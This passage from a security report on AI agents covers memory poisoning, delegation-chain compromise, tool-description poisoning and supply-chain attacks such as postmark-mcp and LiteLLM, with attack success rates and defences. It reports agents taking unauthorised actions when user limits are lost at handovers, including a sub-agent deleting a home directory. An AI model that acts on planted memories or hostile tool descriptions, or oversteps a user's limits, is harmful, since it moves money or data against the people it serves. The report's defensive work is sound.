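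Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be very hard in a hospital system with millions of records. They may be right, but they tested only one pair of patients, using small models, a memory of a few records and a retriever that compared spelling rather than meaning. Dong and colleagues' earlier results were mixed. On one hospital dataset, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as legitimate queries rose from 25 to 100, but it stayed above 80% on a second hospital dataset and in the shopping test. One possible reason is that the legitimate queries did not concern the targeted patient or product, so many of them offered little competition. The number of true records about the same subject probably matters more than the size of the memory. *SMSR* (2026) proposes a defence that uses this dilution by true records to set a formal bound on the attacker's success.

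Yang and colleagues ran a larger test with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They loaded each memory system with about 48 ordinary conversations, totaling about 500 messages. The agent then worked through a series of office, travel, banking and chat tasks, and one tool result early in the series contained hostile text. They tested each system in 124 such runs.

| Memory system | What it stores | Runs that stored the text | Later tasks that recalled it | Later tasks it changed | Runs with at least one changed task |
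|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | linked notes | 97.6% | 38.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | a graph of people, things and relations | 100% | 5.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | layers, with a core that is always in the context | 96.0% | 7.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | extracted facts | 47.6% | 19.4% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | linked facts and past episodes | 96.8% | 44.2% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

The legitimate history hardly affected how often the systems stored the hostile text, but it made them recall the text less often. Letta changed the most. Without the history, the text had influenced about 15% of Letta's later tasks, even when more than 30 tasks had passed since it was stored. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories kept the text out of Letta's core memory. Memora did worst. The text affected only about one in 19 of its later tasks, but nearly half of the runs had at least one affected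 task.

These rates are much lower than the 60% from Torres and colleagues, but the two studies counted different things. Yang and colleagues averaged over all later tasks, including many that had nothing to do with the hostile text. Torres and colleagues asked the agent to do the kind of task the attacker had prepared for. Pulipaka and colleagues compared related and unrelated tasks, and found that their agents recalled planted memories about actions in 94% to 98% of related tasks and 13% to 18% of unrelated ones.

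A record with false bank details does no harm until the wholesaler pays the supplier it names, when the agent is likely to retrieve it. Notes from forty earlier payments to the old account would make the agent somewhat less likely to use the false record, but a new supplier has no such history. Even forty notes may not help if the false record is marked as more recent, because the agent also has to accept genuine changes of account.

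The agent can also copy the false record into new notes. After the April invoice, the wholesaler's agent may record in a second note that it used the new account. Yang and colleagues tested attack text that they had refined for each memory system, without the long history. Depending on the system, 37% to 63% of later recalls included entries that the agent had created or rewritten after the original attack. Deleting the note of 3 March may therefore leave the false number in memory.

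### Tests on commercial assistants

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried their attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 and Claude with Sonnet 4.6 each stored the planted memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi K2.6 did so in 22 of 25. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so these rates don't measure how often a new attack would succeed. The tests do show that an attacker can plant memories in products people use. The researchers also cite reports from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 in 2025 and Microsoft in 2026 on web pages that corrupt an agent's memory and planted product recommendations that persist.

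These attacks are harder to fix than EchoLeak, where Microsoft could close the particular routes through which data left, because a planted memory gets in through the normal memory function. A vendor could stop an assistant from storing anything it finds in a document, but the assistant would then also fail to save a deadline or new phone number that the user wanted it to keep.

### Defences

The simplest defence is to instruct the model not to form memories from outside content. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find a wording that cut the share of planted preferences and beliefs that GPT-5.5 stored from 99.8% to 1.2%, and Kimi K2.6's from 95.0% to 6.2%. When they adapted the attack to the new instructions, the rates rose to 15.2% and 64.6%, while Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at zero. A firm therefore can't assume that such instructions will work equally well after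 it changes models. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning, and that storing and recalling more makes an agent better at long tasks but easier to poison.

Trust scores are meant to separate good entries from bad ones before the agent stores them. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues used a language model to help score each candidate entry and lowered the scores as entries aged. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, so the agent stored nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, all with a perfect score, and 54 of those were poisoned. The score mainly measured the model's confidence, and well-written false entries made the model confident. Gao and colleagues got a better result by cleaning the memory. Without defences, poisoned memories shifted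 55% to 67% of responses towards the attacker's answer, depending on the agent, and cleaning reduced this to 27%.

Provenance labels record where each entry came from. Torres and colleagues built them into a filter with three levels of strictness. The middle level has a language model score each entry from 0 to 1 for identifiable origin *o*, reliability *r*, type *t* and usefulness *u*. The filter stores the entry only if

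0.6*u* + 0.4*r* > 0.4 and *t*(1 − *o*) < 0.6.

This level catches commands from untrusted senders much better than false facts. Mail from an untrusted sender has an origin score of 0.2, and an instruction has a type score of 1.0. An instruction in such a mail therefore gets 1.0 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8 on the second test, and the filter rejects it. Contact information has a type score of 0.1, so if the model treats the thief's account number as contact information, the number gets 0.08 and passes. It also passes the first test, with 0.6, if the model rates it as essential but unreliable.

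The strictest level also checks whether an entry contradicts other memories and whether it could change the agent's behaviour. These checks make it more likely to catch the false number, but it might also reject a genuine change of bank. Torres and colleagues report that their full defence, which also screens memories when the agent recalls them, greatly reduces successful attacks while only slightly reducing the agent's usefulness.

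Unlike these filters, a person can telephone the supplier. If the wholesaler requires approval before the agent stores new bank details, the clerk is asked on 3 March, with the suspicious mail at hand, rather than on 14 May, when the payment looks normal. Approving every memory would take far too long for an agent that writes a note after each task, so the firm should require approval only for standing instructions and entries that can redirect money or messages.

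Expiry removes old entries automatically. In the wholesaler's case, a 30-day limit would have deleted the false note before the real invoice arrived, 42 days after the note was written. But a thief who knows when the supplier sends its invoices can plant the note the day before. Dong and colleagues make the same point about MINJA, whose attacker can act just before the victim does. Expiry would also delete the true details of a supplier that bills once a quarter, and a copy of a false entry may get a new date, which restarts the time limit.

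Giving each user a separate memory blocks the basic form of MINJA, because the attacker's records no longer reach other users. Dong and colleagues note that an attacker could still take over a victim's account. Separate memories also prevent users from benefiting from each other's experience, and they offer little protection against hostile mail, which the victim's own agent reads and stores.

The wholesaler can protect bank details more firmly by keeping the account numbers in the accounting system, removing the agent's permission to change them, and having the payment agent use only those numbers. A false note could then stay in memory without affecting where the money goes. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues similarly suggest checking suspicious redirections against a database that nobody can alter. Both approaches work only for facts that have an official record, and much of what makes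 memory useful, such as notes on suppliers' habits, has none. A thief could plant a false note of this kind too, for example that a supplier's deliveries are always complete and need no check.

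## Delegation-chain compromise: how one agent misuses authority received from another

In a delegation-chain compromise, an attacker makes one agent misuse authority it received from another. The attacker may inject text, fake an identity or steal a credential to do this. Restricting one agent's permissions offers little protection if it can ask another agent with wider permissions to act for it. For example, the wholesaler's accounts-payable agent reaches the bank through the payment agent.

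### How authority travels

In the wholesaler's chain, the accounts-payable agent is the orchestrating agent, which means it divides up work and hands parts of it to other agents. The payment agent is its sub-agent. The clerk authorised the orchestrating agent by setting up the process. When the orchestrating agent requests a payment, the payment agent sends the bank's portal a token, which is a string of characters that the portal accepts as proof of permission.

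The payment agent can act at the portal with the clerk's permissions or under its own identity. With the clerk's permissions, it can do anything the clerk can, including releasing the batch it has just prepared. Under its own identity, it has the permissions the firm gave it, regardless of who made the request. If it works for several people under that identity, it needs every permission that any of them needs.

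*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), an internet standard for swapping one token for another, distinguishes two ways of acting for someone. With impersonation, the portal can't tell the agent from the clerk. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token can name both. The difference matters after a theft because, under impersonation, the portal's log shows only the clerk. With an ordinary service account, the log shows only the agent.

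### The confused deputy

A program that has authority from two sources may use the wrong one. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy) describes how this happened with a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output. One customer gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing data.

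Hardy finds no error in the code that wrote the file, but the compiler had no way to specify whether it was using its own authority or the customer's. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. A customer without access to the billing file would have no such reference to give the compiler.

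The payment agent is in the same position as the compiler. It receives an account number from the accounts-payable agent and uses its own permission to pay it. With capabilities, the request would have to include a token for one specific stored account. A thief's email could still put another account number in the message, but the thief couldn't supply the token.

### The intersection rule

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the principle that delegation may copy or narrow the authority a user has granted, but never create or widen it. For any task, an agent should therefore have only the rights that every link in the delegation chain has.

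Suppose the wholesaler's three links have these permissions, where "pay" means preparing a payment:

- **Clerk (*C*):** read invoices, pay stored accounts, release batches
- **Accounts-payable agent (*A*):** read invoices, search contracts, pay stored accounts
- **Payment agent (*P*):** pay stored accounts, pay new accounts, cancel payments

The effective permission is then

*C* ∩ *A* ∩ *P* = {pay stored accounts}.

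The payment agent can pay new accounts because the finance director uses it to refund customers whose details aren't on file. A thief's email gets the accounts-payable agent to request a payment to a new account. If the payment agent uses its own rights, the portal accepts the request. Under the intersection rule, the request fails because neither the clerk nor the accounts-payable agent has the right to pay new accounts.

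The rule works only if each set lists everything a link may cause, directly or by asking someone else. The accounts-payable agent can't reach the bank itself, so a list of its direct access would leave out payments. The intersection would then be empty, and the agent could never pass on an invoice for payment. The rule also doesn't stop misuse inside the intersection, such as paying a forged invoice to an account number on file that a thief has already changed.

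### A weak agent recruits a stronger one

ServiceNow sells software that companies use for IT tickets and other internal work. Its AI product, Now Assist, lets agents find each other and pass on tasks they can't complete alone. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that AppOmni, which sells security software for such platforms, had shown how someone not involved in a task could exploit this feature.

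A researcher at AppOmni set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents for an administrator. One could read and summarise tickets, and the other could also create and change records. He then created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's. As that user, he filed a ticket with instructions hidden in its description. When the administrator had the first agent process the ticket, it called on the second, which copied the text of a confidential ticket into the user's ticket. In other tests, the agents gave a malicious user the administrator role and emailed out the contents of records. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during all the tests.

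By default, the agents ran with the permissions of the person who started the task. Here that person was an administrator, so the check on the user's rights did not stop the copying. The intersection rule would have stopped it, because the summarising agent had no right to change records. But the rule would also have removed much of the benefit of agent discovery, which lets agents get help with things they can't do. A firm that wants both this protection and agent discovery has to decide in advance which requests each agent may make of the others.

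By default, ServiceNow puts agents published to the same channel on the same team, often without the customer realising. ServiceNow told AppOmni that this behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. AppOmni recommends putting agents into small teams that each do one job, and requiring a person to approve any tool call that changes records or sends mail. AppOmni demonstrated the attack but reports no affected companies and doesn't estimate how many customers had the risky settings.

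### False identities and abused sessions

An attacker can misuse an agent without manipulating it if the system mistakes the attacker for an authorized user. In October 2025, AppOmni found a flaw in ServiceNow that made this possible and named it BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420). ServiceNow had added connections that let outside agents communicate with its own. These connections used the same secret for every customer and accepted an email address as proof of the caller's identity. A stranger could therefore impersonate an administrator without a password and have an agent create a new administrator account.

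In this attack, every later permission check may work correctly but apply the wrong person's permissions. The intersection rule gives little protection when the impersonated user is an administrator and the agent has broad rights. ServiceNow fixed the flaw on 30 October, a week after AppOmni's report, and removed the powerful ready-made agent used in the demonstration. Customers who ran the software themselves had to update it. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

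The problem is wider when agents belong to different companies. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets agents find each other and exchange tasks. Each agent publishes an agent card listing its name, skills and address. The card can include a cryptographic signature, but Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) warns that nothing inherently ties the card to the program actually running.

LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle* describes a small test of a dishonest agent card. The researcher ran four dummy agents on one computer and asked a host agent to convert pounds into dollars. The host agent ignored the currency converter and chose a rogue agent whose card claimed that it could do everything well. An attacker who wins tasks this way receives the users' data and can return false answers. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (March 2026) demonstrates a related attack, in which a card contains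 instructions that the host agent's model follows. The host agent receives these instructions before any task has begun.

An agent can also turn hostile after the connection is made. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 tested this with a financial assistant that asks a remote research assistant for market news. The research assistant replied with a series of harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In a second test, the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not asked for. An ordinary user would probably have seen only the final news summary.

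Unit 42 calls this agent session smuggling. It works because the agents remember earlier messages in the session, so the attacker can adapt each new message to the last reply, which isn't possible with a hostile document. Unit 42 had not observed the attack outside its own tests and doesn't regard it as a flaw in A2A itself. The risk is lower when one administrator controls all the agents, as at the wholesaler. It would rise if the wholesaler let suppliers' agents negotiate directly with its own.

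Signed cards can prevent one agent from posing as another. They don't prove that an agent's description of its skills is true, and, as Unit 42 acknowledges, they don't help when an attacker takes over a trusted agent. Unit 42 suggests comparing each request from a remote agent with the user's original task and ending the session if they diverge. This might catch a request to buy shares when the user asked for news, but plausible follow-up questions would be harder to catch.

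### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Criminals have already used stolen delegated tokens on a large scale. Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams. Customers connect Drift to their Salesforce systems, which hold their client and sales records, and Drift keeps an OAuth token for each connection. According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, Salesloft confirmed that attackers had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens.

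*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 to at least 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce systems, including support cases and user records. They then searched the data for passwords and access keys that might open other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. A week later, the investigators found that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

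The number of victims is unclear. CyberScoop quotes Austin Larsen of Google as saying that over 700 organisations were "potentially impacted", while CPO Magazine reports that Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". Larsen's figure may include firms whose tokens the attackers held but never used.

The attackers called Salesforce directly, using tokens that Salesforce customers had issued to Drift. They did not need to trick Drift's language model, so even perfect defences against prompt injection would not have reduced a firm's exposure. It is debatable whether the thefts count as AI agent incidents, since the same thing could have happened to any connected application. But they show the risk of an agent vendor storing many customers' delegated access in one place.

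### Limits that get lost without an attacker

Even when every agent and token is genuine, a user's limits can get lost as agents hand work to each other. Xu and colleagues report that in July 2026 a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up one project folder, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed the behaviour and traced it to an agent that had full access to the file system. Restricting the sub-agent to the permissions that every link in the chain holds would not have prevented this, because the user also had the right to delete those files. Only the request limited the work to one folder, so an agent's authority has to be restricted by the task's limits as well as by each link's permissions.

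Xu and colleagues built a benchmark of 600 harmless office tasks to measure how often this happens. Each task includes work the agents should do and actions that need the user's explicit approval. In one, the agents check supplier payments and draft a batch, but may not issue or post anything until the user approves. The agents have the tools for the restricted actions throughout. There is no attacker, and any pressure to overstep comes from the agents' tendency to finish the job.

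The researchers gave the tasks to single agents, to groups of peers that pass work among themselves, and to hierarchies in which supervisors divide the work. These are the averages for five models without added defences:

| Arrangement | Tasks with an unauthorised action | Tasks with all required work done |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.4% | 85.1% |
| Two peers | 0.8% | 87.0% |
| Eight peers | 0.6% | 85.7% |
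| Hierarchy, one level of supervisors | 2.7% | 93.9% |
| Hierarchy, two levels | 11.7% | 98.1% |
| Hierarchy, three levels | 19.8% | 98.6% |

The third level of supervisors raised the rate of completed work by half a percentage point and the rate of unauthorised actions by eight points, so a firm would have little reason to add it. Xu and colleagues attribute the increase in unauthorised actions to the supervisors, who restate the task before it reaches an agent with tools. The number of agents doesn't explain the increase, since the eight peers rarely overstepped. In more than 70% of the cases where the user's limit was lost, it was lost at the first handover, regardless of how many levels the hierarchy had.

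Putting a strong model in charge of weaker ones can make unauthorised actions more common. Hierarchies with GPT-5.6 Sol leading the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano took unauthorised actions in 24.9% of tasks, compared with an average of 9.4% for all-Nano hierarchies and 1.0% for all-Sol ones. All-Sol teams weakened or dropped the limit in 44.7% of runs, but in hierarchies the Sol agents at the bottom held back anyway. Companies have a financial reason to build mixed teams, and testing Sol by itself wouldn't reveal the risk.

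The tasks ran in simulated offices. The deeper hierarchies also had more handovers and tool calls, so the results don't isolate the effect of depth. They also don't show what would happen if an attacker deliberately exploited the lost limits.

### Short-lived and narrow tokens

A token that expires soon and permits little is less useful to a thief. Jones gives an example in which a service exchanges the token it received for a new one that works at a single backend system for one minute. The wholesaler's payment agent could get a token that permits only one payment of €8,400 to the supplier's stored account, so anyone who copied it could do little except make that payment.

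Shorter lifetimes for access tokens would probably not have stopped the Drift thefts on their own. Salesloft had to revoke refresh tokens as well as access tokens, and a refresh token lets its holder obtain new access tokens after the old ones expire. Narrower permissions might have helped more. A sales chat agent needs contact details, but it may not need to export every support case, and a customer might have pasted a password into one.

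Token exchange also complicates revocation. The new token is not tied to the original, so revoking the original doesn't necessarily cancel tokens that agents have already obtained with it. Jones leaves this to each implementation, so responders need to know how their own system behaves.

### Recording who acts for whom

Under the same standard, a token can name the clerk as the person represented, the payment agent as the current actor and the accounts-payable agent as an earlier actor. This would give investigators a record that a service account does not provide. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that incident reports track delegation and trust boundaries so readers can find where a breach began.

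The server that issues the tokens has to work out the intersection and put only those rights into the new token, because the record doesn't enforce the intersection rule. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* quotes the standard's rule that receiving systems ignore earlier actors when they decide on access. The bank's portal would therefore not check what the accounts-payable agent was allowed to do.

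The same write-up, an unsigned one from February 2026, argues that a token's record of handovers between agents can be false. A compromised agent could present a user's token together with another agent's credential from an unrelated task. Because both are valid, the server may issue a token that records a handover that never took place. The write-up is based on the text of the standard, was prepared with help from AI tools, and reports no test on a live system. Firms can reduce the risk by having tokens name in advance which agents may use them, and by keeping a separate record of handovers on a server.

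*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the token exchange standard has no common rules for preserving and checking a delegation chain across several exchanges. The proposal, from June 2026, would add such rules. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to record which agent acts for which user. Both are drafts, so a firm that buys agents from two vendors can't yet assume that the agents record delegation in the same way.

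Who narrows the permissions also matters. Xu and colleagues compared two defences that both start from a policy derived from the user's request. In the first, software outside the agents checks every tool call against the original policy. This reduced unauthorised actions for every model setup, and the share of completed tasks fell by only 1.6 percentage points overall. In the second, each agent passes the policy on with the task and may narrow it for the next agent. This eliminated unauthorised actions but blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the work required, because agents couldn't foresee what later steps would need and removed too many permissions. Completion fell by as much as 36.3 points. For the wholesaler, this is a reason to let a central server decide what goes into each token, rather than the agent that passes on the work.

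### Approval at each handover

It makes more sense for a firm to let requests within the intersection pass and have a person decide on the rest than to have a person approve every handover between agents. For the wholesaler, approving every handover would mean a decision on each invoice before the payment agent starts, on top of the clerk's release of the batch. Nearly all of these requests would be routine, and a clerk who approves dozens a day may stop reading them. Xu and colleagues' central check roughly follows the selective approach. It requires confirmation when the user has reserved an action or when it is unclear whether the request covers that action. In their main tests, however, the software gave all these confirmations automatically, so the results don't show how well people would make the decisions.

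Unit 42 recommends sending the approval request to the person through a channel the model can't influence, such as a push notification or a fixed part of the program's interface. Otherwise a compromised agent could describe a payment to a thief as a routine invoice. Ordinary software, rather than the agent, should fill in the account numbers for the clerk to compare. Such an approval step would have interrupted AppOmni's ticket attack before the agent copied anything. It would have made no difference in the Drift thefts, because the attackers used the tokens without going through an agent.

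## Compromised tools, connectors and software packages

A company that restricts its agent's permissions still relies on software that other people wrote. The wholesaler's clerk can compare account numbers before she releases a payment, but she can't tell what a mail connector does with a message the agent passes to it. A trusted component can become harmful in three main ways: a tool's description can contain malicious instructions for the model, a connector update can introduce harmful code after several clean versions, or an attacker can tamper with a software package that the agent framework loads.

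### Instructions in a tool's description

A model chooses which tool to call based on short descriptions written by the tools' authors. When an agent connects to an MCP server, a program that offers tools through the protocol, the server sends these descriptions and the harness puts them into the context. An instruction in a description can therefore steer the model, much as one in an invoice can. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) credits the security company Invariant Labs with naming this attack tool poisoning.

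Suppose the wholesaler starts buying abroad and adds a free connector for exchange rates. The connector's description explains the conversion correctly but also includes a false rule about which account number belongs in payment messages. The next day, while processing a domestic invoice, the agent follows that rule and sends the thief's account number to the payment agent. The log shows an ordinary call to a trusted tool. Tighter permissions for the exchange-rate tool would not have helped, because the agent never called it.

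Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, measured how often this works. They took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and added a poisoned tool to a server's list. They then gave the model a harmless request and recorded the tool calls it wrote. An attack succeeded only if the model used a legitimate tool for the harmful action. The benchmark has 1,348 cases, although the paper's breakdown by type adds up to 1,497. These are the averages for 20 model settings:

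| Type of attack | What the poisoned description does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | demands a harmful action before the service the user asked for | 36.7% |
| Background rule | presents the harmful action as a required check before other work | 26.7% |
| Changed detail | alters one part of a legitimate action, such as the recipient of a mail | 46.7% |

The wholesaler's case belongs in the last row. Attacks of this type may work best because the agent still calls the tool the user wanted. Across all types, the average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3% of cases. In 18.9% of the attacks scored as failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself, which could still cause harm if the tool runs malicious code.

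Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their results on reasoning support this, since Qwen3-32b failed 58.5% of the time with its reasoning mode on and 23.7% with it off. Their results on model size are mixed. With reasoning on, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 was safer than the 8-billion one, and the 235-billion one was safer than the 32-billion one.

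All these models are now old, and newer ones resist hostile documents much better. But that resistance may not extend to hostile tool descriptions. When the researchers inserted attack texts from an older benchmark of hostile tool results into tool descriptions, the attacks succeeded against Qwen3-8b 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for texts written for descriptions. A firm therefore needs a separate test for poisoned descriptions.

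Several projects from 2026 extend this work. *MCP-ITP* (2026) automates the attack, a step Wang and colleagues had proposed for future research. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) also lists MCP Security Bench and MCP-SafetyBench, which cover more stages of an agent's work. It lists ShareLock as well, which spreads an attack over several tool descriptions, so a reviewer who reads each one separately could miss it. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the problem across agent frameworks.

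Wang and colleagues suggest scanning a tool's description for suspicious commands when the tool is registered. One warning sign is a description that sets rules for other tools. For example, there is no reason for an exchange-rate tool's description to mention payments. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines hidden characters that reach the model but are invisible to the person approving the description. Software should therefore remove these characters before the person or the model receives the description.

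Another defence, TRUSTDESC, replaces the author's description of a tool with one generated from the tool's code. This helps against false descriptions, but it would not make a tool with harmful code safe.

### A connector that changed: postmark-mcp

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. In September 2025, someone published a connector called postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, the publisher had copied the code from Postmark's official repository. Postmark was not involved and had not published its own connector on npm. After 15 clean versions, version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address.

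*Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), from Thailand's national computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, says that the package appeared on 15 September and turned malicious on 17 September. These dates conflict with Koi's account, which suggests that users had trusted the connector for months. The download figures fit ThaiCERT's dates. Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week, and Paubox, an email security company, gives a total of 1,643 before the package was removed, little more than a week's worth. Users probably trusted the package more because of Postmark's name than because of two days of clean versions.

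Koi, which sells protection against such packages, estimates that about 300 organisations used the connector and together leaked 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that 20% of weekly downloads were in active use, and admits that the figures are a guess.

The agent used the connector to send an email, and the connector sent it and reported success. The attack did not involve any instructions to the model, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would have leaked the email. The evidence was in the mail logs, which Postmark told users to check. The publisher later deleted the package from npm, but copies that companies had already installed kept working.

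### A poisoned package: LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program use models from many providers through one interface. Agent frameworks such as CrewAI and DSPy build on it. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. The attack went as follows:

1. Attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran as part of their build process. The developers had not fixed the scanner's version, so their system fetched the compromised one.
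2. All build steps shared one environment, as Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain. The scanner could therefore read the credentials for publishing new releases.
3. With these credentials, the attackers uploaded their versions directly to PyPI, bypassing the normal release process.
4. On each affected machine, the malware collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's. Version 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, even if no program was using LiteLLM.
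5. If the malware found credentials for a Kubernetes cluster (a group of servers managed together), it read the cluster's secrets and tried to install a backdoor on every server.

The first people to report the attack to PyPI had received the malicious version indirectly, through an MCP plugin in the code editor Cursor that pulled in the package, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). A bug made the malware keep starting copies of itself until the machine crashed. Many firms could have received LiteLLM the same way. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, cites an analysis by Daniel Hnyk that found 2,337 packages depending on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed the malicious versions.

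Accounts of the attack disagree on its length and reach:

| Account | Time on PyPI | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | about 40 minutes | – |
| Hnyk, cited by Willison | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| Help Net Security | three hours | nearly 47,000 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | over 119,000 |

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) is the most reliable source for both figures because PyPI runs the registry and carried out the quarantine. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the first upload at 10:39 UTC. PyPI's timings then put the first report at about 11:58 and the quarantine at about 13:11. If the packages had been live for only 40 minutes, PyPI would have quarantined them before anyone reported them. Hnyk's count may be correct for the 46 minutes it covers.

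Even PyPI's figure does not give the number of victims, because automated build systems may download the same package many times. Firms checking their own systems should look for installations up to 16:00 UTC, the end of the longer period in LiteLLM's notice.

The name of the malware is also doubtful. Help Net Security, summarising an OWASP report, blames an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw, but describes it in one place as something users downloaded and in another as the attacker that published the packages. The LiteLLM and PyPI notices describe malware that steals credentials and don't mention the bot, so they don't support the claim that an AI system carried out the attack on its own. Datadog Security Labs attributes the attack to a campaign called TeamPCP, which had already reached Trivy.

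In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The domain count is better evidence of the attack's reach than the download count, but a domain's presence in the archive doesn't prove that anyone used that company's credentials.

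### The second LiteLLM compromise

After March, LiteLLM's developers signed their container images, limited who could publish and replaced long-lived publishing credentials with short-lived ones. But on 21 October 2026, their own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, which stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites an estimate of about 49,000 downloads from the security company Wiz.

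The attack was possible because the company accidentally published a master key for an internal tool that runs AI agents in May. It removed the file but didn't revoke the key. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack from that key to three stolen GitHub tokens. The attacker used these to change the release process, approve the release and delete records of it. The signature correctly showed that the package came from LiteLLM's pipeline, but the attacker controlled the pipeline.

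The malware also looked for login files for coding agents, including Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cursor. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

### What OWASP's advisory counts measure

A security advisory is a project's public notice of a flaw. OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*, version 2.01, tracks 53 agent projects, of which 28 are coding agents. Help Net Security gives the five projects with the most advisories:

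| Project | Advisories |
|---|---|
| n8n, a workflow platform | 57 |
| Claude Code | 22 |
| AutoGPT | 15 |
| Dify | 13 |
| Roo-Code | 11 |

These counts reflect scrutiny as well as weakness, because a flaw adds to the count only if someone finds it and the project publishes it:

expected advisories = number of flaws × P(found) × P(published | found).

Suppose one project has 40 flaws. Researchers find half of them, and the project publishes advisories for all 20. Another project has 200 flaws, but few people examine it. They find only 10, and the project publishes advisories for five. The second project looks safer although it has five times as many flaws.

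The counts also give minor and serious flaws equal weight. One serious flaw, in Cursor (CVE-2026-22708), let an attacker alter the agent's environment so that commands on a pre-approved list ran harmful code. A firm choosing between two products would learn more from how serious their flaws were and how quickly the developers fixed them.

### What ordinary supply-chain response covers

Existing security practices address most of the LiteLLM case. A lock file records the exact version and checksum of every package, so a new release isn't installed unnoticed. The March attack didn't affect the official LiteLLM container image because its developers had specified exact package versions. Firms that installed a malicious version need to replace every credential on the machine and look for backdoors, as they would after any credential theft.

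PyPI also recommends a cooldown, in which the installer refuses any version less than, say, three days old. This would have blocked all three malicious LiteLLM versions, which PyPI or the developers removed within hours. It would have blocked postmark-mcp for only three days, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the public record of that package, dates from 26 September, nine days after the harmful version appeared. A cooldown works only if someone else discovers the problem before it ends. It can also delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises firms to pair it with vulnerability scanning.

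If the firm had installed a clean version of postmark-mcp, a lock file would have kept it on that version. A lock file can't do this for a connector that runs on the vendor's servers, where the vendor can change the code at any time. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) points out that MCP has no version pinning for tool descriptions, so a server that passed an audit may behave differently later. A firm can store a copy of each approved description and have software block the tool when the text changes. This would catch a new instruction to the model, but not new code behind an unchanged description. For a mail connector, the firm could also compare the recipients in the mail log with those the agent specified.

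Poisoned tool descriptions change the investigation most. With an ordinary malicious package, responders look for the machines that installed or ran it. A poisoned description can do harm even if its tool never runs, so responders have to find every task that had the description in its context. If the wholesaler's exchange-rate connector was active for three weeks, they have to check all payments from those weeks, including domestic ones. Removing the connector doesn't delete any false account number that the agent saved to memory.

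## What reported incidents show about causes

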